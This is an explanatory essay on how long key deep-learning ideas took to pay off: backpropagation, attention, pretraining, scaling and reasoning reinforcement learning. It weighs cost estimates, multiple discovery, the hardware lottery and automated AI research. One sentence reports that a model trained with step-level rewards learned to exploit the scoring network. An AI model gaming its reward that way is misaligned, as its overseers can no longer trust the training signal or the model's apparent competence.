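Researchers could have tried it in 2020, because PPO was three years old, the program that checks the answers can be a few lines long, and GPT-3 could already do some arithmetic. But GPT-3 would rarely have solved a hard problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs 10,000 attempts on average for each reward. The table assumes solutions of 1,000 tokens, two operations per parameter per token, and the price per operation of the GPT-2 run. It leaves out the cost of updating the weights.

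| Success rate | Attempts per reward | Operations per reward | Cost per reward | Groups of 16 with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% (R1-Zero's start on AIME) | 6.4 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | $0.10 | 93% |
| 1% | 100 | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | $1.50 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | $15 | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | $150 | 0.16% |

If only one attempt in 10,000 had succeeded, only about one in twenty of DeepSeek's training steps would have contained any correct solutions. If that rate did not improve, the whole run would have produced about 530 correct solutions. Collecting a million would have taken more than ten times the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

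Lucky guesses make this problem worse because they are rewarded too. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A model that truly solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise guesses would earn about ten of every eleven rewards by luck, and training would mostly reinforce bad reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model. If the base model chooses the right step too rarely, wrong steps that sometimes lead to the right answer can become more likely, and training gets stuck.

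A sensible team would have started with easier questions. On problems that GPT-3 solved one time in ten, each reward would have cost about 15 cents, so 100,000 rewards would have cost $15,000. Training on these might well have produced a model that was good at school arithmetic, but not o1, partly because GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, while DeepSeek allowed solutions of up to 32,768 tokens and later twice that.

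### What the base model has to know

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so outsiders can't run this experiment. The closest evidence comes from small models. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on one model with 7 billion parameters and another with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both started repeating themselves as their solutions got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, and DeepSeek advises others to use large models.

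DeepSeek's results suggest that size was not the whole problem. DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model trained on a lot of mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own tuned version. Alibaba had released the base model before o1 came out, so it had not been trained on o1's answers.

Alibaba trained the general model behind it on about 7 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, this took 3 × 10²³ operations, the same as GPT-3. So OpenAI had enough compute in 2020 to train a base model good enough for some reasoning training. Such a model needed a smaller network than GPT-3, more than twenty times as much text, and then extra training on mathematics.

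Other work also suggests that the training text matters. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that this kind of reinforcement learning works less well on Meta's Llama models than on Alibaba's Qwen models, and cites several studies that stress the importance of training between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that rewards are especially scarce when a model has never encountered a subject or style of reasoning. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) uses GPT-5 because a model without basic skill at writing programs for graphics chips would get no learning signal.

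DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training text contained a lot of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. A 2020 team could have collected mathematics and code but, like the GPT-2 team, would have had no stronger model to learn from. Learning from a stronger model helps a great deal. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, the model scored 72.6 percent on AIME, compared with 47.0 percent for a model of the same size trained only by reinforcement learning.

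A more plausible date for an early o1 is 2023. GPT-4, released that March, scored 126 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-4o, the likely base of o1, scored 129. The difference is small, so reasoning training would probably have worked on GPT-4 too, about a year and a half before o1. It would have cost more because GPT-4 was slow and expensive to run.

Knowing which method to use would have saved some of that time. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps, but found that steps are hard to define and check, and that the model learned to exploit the network that scored them. A team in 2023 could easily have spent a year on this approach, which sounds more promising than rewarding only the final answer.

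If OpenAI had not built o1, another company would probably have built a similar model within about a year. DeepSeek had published GRPO and applied it to mathematics problems in early 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot released a reasoning model similar to R1, Kimi 1.5, in the same month as R1. But by then both companies knew from o1 that the approach could work, which may have persuaded them to keep training for thousands of steps.

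## What the cases share and how many years an idea could have saved

In the table below, the payoff is the first result that changed what many other researchers or customers used. The lag is the time from the first statement of the idea to its payoff.

| Idea | First stated | Payoff | Lag in years | Limiting input | Independent discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | Mid-1990s (reading checks) | About 25 | Convincing demonstrations until 1986, then compute and data | At least five people or groups by 1986 |
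| Better starting weights; rectified units | 1998; 1969 | 2010 (digit record); 2012 (AlexNet) | 12; 43 | Compute and labeled images | None clearly documented |
| Skip connections in deep networks | 2015 | 2015 | Under 1 | None for long, since few networks were deep enough to need them | Two groups within seven months |
| Convolution | 1979 | Mid-1990s (checks); 2012 (photographs) | About 15; 33 | Compute and labeled photographs | Trained versions for speech in 1987 and images in 1989, not fully independent |
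| Attention | 2014 | 2017 (transformer) | 3 | The idea of dropping recurrence | Facebook came close; a relative dates from 1991 |
| Pretraining on text | 2015 | 2018 | 3 | Willingness to try it | Three groups in the first half of 2018 |
| Scaling up pretraining | 2017 | 2020 (GPT-3) | 3 | Money, and evidence that a lower loss was useful | Three other companies were building ever larger models |
| Reinforcement learning on language models | 2019 | 2022 (assistants); 2024 (reasoning) | 3; 5 | Base models that sometimes succeed | Two Chinese companies in the same month, after o1 |

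The oldest ideas took decades to prove useful, and did so at around the same time, which suggests that the same things had held them back. The ideas first stated since 2014 all proved useful within five years.

The field probably does use new ideas somewhat faster now, but a list drawn up in 2026 may exaggerate the change because it can't include an idea from 2015 that will take 25 years to come into wide use. The lags also depend on how loosely one defines an idea. If the fast weight networks of 1991 count as attention, the lag for attention is 26 years instead of 3, and if the LSTM's additive memory counts as a skip connection, the lag for skip connections is 18 years.

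### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. One of their examples, quoted by Kelly (2010), is the electric railroad. Once railroads and electric motors existed, somebody was bound to combine them, and at least six men claimed to have invented the result.

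The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Two years earlier he had proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those with only one known discoverer. *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains that he still thought a genius could speed up discovery by doing the work of many other scientists, without being indispensable.

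Lists of examples show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a database that includes nearly all newly determined protein structures, 2.9 percent involved more than one team, and a 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate. If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of being published by someone else, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. Important problems attract more people, however, and if the yearly chance is 10 percent, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12 percent.

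*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* looks only at major inventions, about 190 of them, made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, several people had described a workable mechanism or made a serious attempt, and for 72 there were several successes or near-successes.

The eight cases look more like those major inventions than like ordinary papers, as one would expect of a list of famous ideas. Backpropagation is the clearest example, since four more people or groups found it in the 15 years after Linnainmaa. At that rate, the chance that nobody would find it in a given decade is about 7 percent. The recent cases are weaker evidence of inevitability, because researchers now read each other's papers within days and no longer work in isolation.

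Multiple discovery is also weak evidence of when an idea becomes useful. Julius Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, but it almost certainly couldn't have worked with the materials of the time. His patent came to light when Bell Labs filed its own in 1948. The transistor would have come just as soon without Lilienfeld, and the same is probably true of attention without the researchers who described related mechanisms in 1991.

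Clancy thinks the main risk lies with ideas that seem important only in hindsight, because few people are looking for them. Careful selection of training text, one of the changes that improved language models, fits that description better than any of the eight ideas. Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that inventions with only one inventor often began with an accident or an error.

### The hardware lottery

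*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains the long lags differently. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Others had to rediscover ideas such as the stored program a century later.

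For decades, the available hardware and software suited other approaches better than neural networks. The ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s fetched data from memory through a single channel, which made them slow at multiplying the large grids of numbers that networks depend on. Some machines, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, could do many calculations at once, but most of these projects favored logic programs, and the Connection Machine's maker went bankrupt after its military funding ran out. AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited symbolic AI, while people who wanted to train networks mostly had to write their own low-level code. Graphics chips later let researchers train networks with far less hardware. A year after Google trained its cat network on 16,000 processor cores, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

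This account fits convolution and rectified units very well, and it explains part of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. But suitable hardware was already on sale before attention replaced recurrence and before pretraining on text began in 2018, so the account does not explain why the first took three years or why the second did not happen sooner. Hooker also goes too far in saying it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors, since LeCun's group trained a four-layer network on a workstation in 1989.

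*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) cites Hooker's argument but calls hardware and data an incomplete explanation. It adds that researchers kept their networks small because they misapplied statistical theory and mistakenly believed that large networks must overfit.

Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang measured how little knowledge was missing by writing down everything that an expert who knew the best practices of 2011 would need to be told to train a network with 95 percent accuracy on ImageNet. It took 1,032 bits, or 129 bytes, which is less than a short text message. The hardware was nearly ready too. A 34-layer residual network, which is roughly comparable, would have taken about a month to train on the two gaming cards used for AlexNet. But the description is that short only because whoever writes it already knows which settings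 work.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers build their understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes the program as computation gets cheaper. Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, which followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Another is speech recognition, where statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract from the 1970s on.

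Several of the eight cases follow this pattern. AlexNet beat hand-designed image features. Leech and colleagues note that before 2018, language systems passed text through separate modules for tasks such as splitting sentences and tagging parts of speech. Pretrained networks made most of these modules unnecessary. DeepSeek rewarded only final answers after failing to get rewards for individual steps to work.

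The lesson is much less useful as a guide to timing. Sutton writes that massively more computation arrives over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", but someone who bet on large convolutional networks in 1989 would have waited 23 years for them to work well on photographs. The lesson also doesn't help researchers choose between general methods. LSTMs and transformers both learn nearly everything from examples, yet transformers seem to scale much better. Google's cat network was about as general as a method can be, but few people adopted it.

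Some human knowledge also remained useful. Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in an image, an exception that Sutton allows. The gains from better training text came from people or models judging which pages were worth training on.

### Could other methods have filled the role?

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, doubts that deep learning was special. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that other methods could have produced many of the same improvements if neither deep networks in 2012 nor transformers in 2017 had attracted attention.

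Donoho attributes progress to three practices that became easy in the 2010s: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing in public challenges with a single score. He notes that such challenges had brought other methods to human-level performance at recognizing faces, fingerprints and voices before deep learning was popular. Industry then spent billions on deep learning, and equal spending on other methods would have improved them too. Donoho also cites later work showing that a more mathematically coherent design could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012 with far less computation.

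The evidence supports a modest version of this claim. Convolutional networks trained with modern methods match transformers on images, so another architecture could have filled the transformer's role. The contest to retrain GPT-2 shows how much shared code and a public score can speed up progress. Shared practices may also explain some of the short lags since 2014.

The stronger claim, that methods other than neural networks would have done as well, has much less support. Support vector machines had the field's attention before 2012, yet the winning error on ImageNet fell by only 2.4 points in the year before AlexNet. If methods improve at different rates as compute grows, equal spending would also widen the gap between them. Other methods might never have attracted that spending, because investors put billions into deep learning after it had produced results. A design that someone found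 years later, knowing what AlexNet had done, is weak evidence that anyone would have entered it in the 2012 competition.

### From gains to years

Suppose a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of *G*, and the largest training runs grow by a factor of *g* each year. People using the old method can wait until their budgets have grown by *G*, which takes

$$\text{years}=\frac{\ln G}{\ln g}$$

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Compute budgets grew more slowly before about 2010. If they only kept pace with Moore's law, which the same paper puts at 32-fold growth in ten years, the yearly growth factor *g* was 1.41. Schmidhuber's rule that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years gives a *g* of 1.58.

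| Change | Gain | Years at 4.1 | Years at 1.58 | Years at 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better split of compute between model and data | 3.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Transformer, fitted to published models | 7.2 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Reasoning training | 10 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Image recognition methods, 2012 to 2019 | 44 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| Transformer at 2017 budgets | 77 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
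| Transformer at 2023 budgets | 352 | 4.2 | 12.7 | 16.9 |

At the recent pace, even the largest gain equals only about four years of growth in budgets. Doubling *G* adds only half a year, so uncertainty about the gain matters less than one might expect. The two extreme estimates for the transformer differ by a factor of almost 50, which amounts to less than three years.

The columns for slower growth are more misleading, because the 9 to 17 years they give for the transformer before 2010 come from gains of 77 and 352 at compute budgets that nobody had then. A transformer could have used about a fifth of the compute to match an LSTM trained for a month on a fast desktop computer in 2002, which would have saved 3.5 to 4.6 years. For a 1989 workstation, the fitted curves give a gain of 0.5, so the transformer would have needed twice as much compute and set the user back about two years.

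For a month on two graphics cards in 2007, the transformer's gain is a factor of about 21, or between 7 and 9 years, but the resulting language model would still be weak, with a perplexity of about 90. The formula also assumes that compute grows smoothly, whereas the cards provided about 170 times as much compute as the 2002 desktop, a jump eight times as large as the transformer's gain.

### What GPT-2 would have cost earlier

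Prices give a rough check on these numbers. OpenAI's GPT-2 run cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the improvement in computing prices at 30 percent a year. At that rate, the same run would have cost about $270,000 in 2012 and $1.7 million in 2005.

The figure for 2012 seems reasonable. A five-week run would have needed about 700 graphics cards of the kind used for AlexNet, which would have cost about $200,000 at Epoch AI's estimate of $300 a card, or $350,000 at the launch price of $500. The figure for 2005 is probably much too low, because the trend can't simply be extended back to before the switch to graphics chips. A good desktop computer of 2005 could perhaps do 3 billion useful operations a second, so a five-week run would have needed more than 100,000 such computers. Even at an assumed $500 each, they would have cost over $50 million. Schmidhuber's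 rule gives $27 million. A team willing to program graphics chips by hand, as one project did in 2004 for a 20-fold speedup, might have reduced the cost to a few million dollars.

These estimates count only arithmetic, not memory or communication. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and training with Adam stores four numbers for each: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, that takes 24 gigabytes, the combined memory of eight of the larger gaming cards of 2012. If each machine holds a full copy of the model, the machines also have to exchange 6 gigabytes of gradients after every training step. Over an ordinary office network of the time, this would have taken about 48 seconds, so the cards would have spent most of their time waiting. No convenient software existed for either problem.

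The text would also have been hard to get in 2005. OpenAI chose web pages by Reddit votes, and Reddit launched only that year. Google had plenty of web text by 2007, but most research groups did not.

If the training recipes and text selection of 2025 would have cut GPT-2's compute by a factor of 15 to 40, training the model in 2012 would have cost $7,000 to $18,000, which many university groups could have afforded. In 2005 it would still have cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars, with no guarantee that anyone would find a use for it.

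### Three objections to the arithmetic

The formula treats growth in compute as fixed, but AlexNet's success drew money into the field and sped up that growth. An earlier success might have done the same. If a convincing result had raised annual growth from 1.41-fold to 4.1-fold in 2009, three years early, compute budgets in 2012 would have been about 25 times larger, which is a bigger gain than most single ideas provide.

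This objection is strong for the years just before 2012 and much weaker for the 1980s. According to Hooker, a new generation of chips typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop. Several groups built special chips for neural networks around 1990, but general-purpose processors improved so quickly that a specialized design could soon lose its advantage, and there was no consumer market to pay for the next version. A better digit reader would hardly have created one, whereas video games eventually brought in millions of customers.

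Another problem is that ideas depend on one another. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured separately multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, which would be worth 2.2 years at the recent pace, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold gain, or 1.5 years. In other cases, an idea needs others to be useful. A transformer without skip connections or suitable step sizes might not have trained at all, and the better split between model size and data was worth almost nothing until someone trained large models. So the value of sending one idea back depends on what the recipients already had, and sending a complete recipe could be worth more than sending its parts separately.

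Finally, people may neglect an idea even after it is published. Linnainmaa's algorithm was available from 1970, and the fast weight networks from 1991, but they had little effect on the researchers who later needed them. Clancy gives an example from mathematics during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

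Methods that need scale are more likely to be neglected, because small tests can hide their advantage. A reasonable person who tested a transformer on a 1989 workstation would have rejected it. So the formula often overestimates how many years the oldest ideas could have saved.

### Testing with models trained on old text

All these arguments rely on guesses about what people could have worked out at the time. We may be able to test some of them with language models trained only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They want to see whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as a helicopter patented in 1935, the ideas in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and a photocopying process patented in 1942. They also mention a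 question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

So far the results are modest. In one test, the researchers showed models trained on old text some examples of Python, a modern programming language, and let them try each new problem 100 times. The models solved a few, and the larger ones solved more, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model received a function that shifts each letter forward in the alphabet and changed a plus sign to a minus to write one that shifts each letter back.

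For deep learning, one could train a model on text up to 1969 and ask it how to correct the hidden layers of a network. If its answers often included something like backpropagation, the idea was probably easy to reach from what was known by then. One could also train a model on text up to 2013 and ask it how a translation network should handle long sentences. Asking each question thousands of times would show how often an idea comes up, which historians can't learn from a single course of events.

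Such a test would have serious weaknesses. Later knowledge easily leaks into the model. Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, although the researchers filtered its training text for anachronisms. They also used modern Claude models to train it to hold a conversation. Scanned books are full of errors, and in the researchers' experiments, training on machine-transcribed text was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or 70 percent after simple cleaning. They chose 1930 as the cutoff because American works from before then are in the public domain, so a model with a 1969 cutoff would need permission for a lot of its text.

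The question itself is a subtler leak, because asking how to train hidden layers implies that this is worth doing, which many researchers in 1970 doubted. The experiment could therefore show that an idea followed from what people knew, but it would be weaker evidence of whether anyone would have looked for it. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a model of this size can't match a good researcher of the period. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were already training a model comparable to GPT-3, and estimated that they could collect enough old text for one like the original ChatGPT.

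### Automated research without more compute

The same history bears on a current dispute about whether progress would accelerate, with the same amount of compute, if AI systems did nearly all AI research much faster than people can. The usual model depends on one number, *r*. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, the efficiency of AI software rises by a factor of 2^*r*. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress accelerates. Anson Ho reports in an essay for Epoch AI that published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

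Ho thinks these estimates contain two large errors in opposite directions. They assume software efficiency improves about threefold a year. If the true rate is closer to tenfold, as Ho believes, *r* should be several times higher. But they also count gains from using an old idea at larger scale as gains from research. If budgets had been frozen in 2017, the transformer's gain would have stayed at about 77 instead of growing to 352, however many researchers there were.

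A shortage of compute would also slow the search for new ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many changes look good in small experiments but fail in large ones, so they have to be tested at large scale. Ho adds that human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on models as small as GPT-2. DeepSeek's failures on small models fit this claim about reasoning. The claim is less convincing for human feedback, because contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model slightly smaller than GPT-2 to those of the original GPT-3.

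The other side also has real cases. By March 2026, contestants had made training a small GPT-2 about 31 times faster on eight chips of the same kind, and a lookup table of common phrases later cut the time much further. Better text selection needed mainly judgment and a classifier that took little compute. The transformer could have run on 2015 hardware, but nobody had thought of it. Ho accepts that better data might get around the compute bottleneck, and that some undiscovered methods could scale much better than present ones. But the contest is especially well suited to fast research, because a run takes seconds or minutes and most of the ideas were already in print. Researchers can't do hundreds of runs that each take months on thousands of chips.

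Suppose a sudden burst of automated research in 2015 had produced the transformer and the training recipes and text selection methods of 2025. On the hardware of that time, the transformer was equivalent to roughly 34 to 81 times more compute, and the recipes and text selection together were equivalent to about 15 times more. If these gains multiply, the total is between 500 and 1,200 times, or four and a half to five years of growth in compute at 4.1-fold a year. Gaining that much within months would have been an enormous but limited change, since further progress would have required either more compute or ideas that nobody has had even now.

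Ho tends to doubt that an explosion would happen without more compute, but puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within a year at about 15 percent. By the same formula, that improvement equals about eight years of growth in compute. None of the eight cases shows a gain near that size on fixed hardware. But the cases can't rule one out, because they show only what people found at human speed, and the dispute is largely about how many good ideas are still undiscovered.
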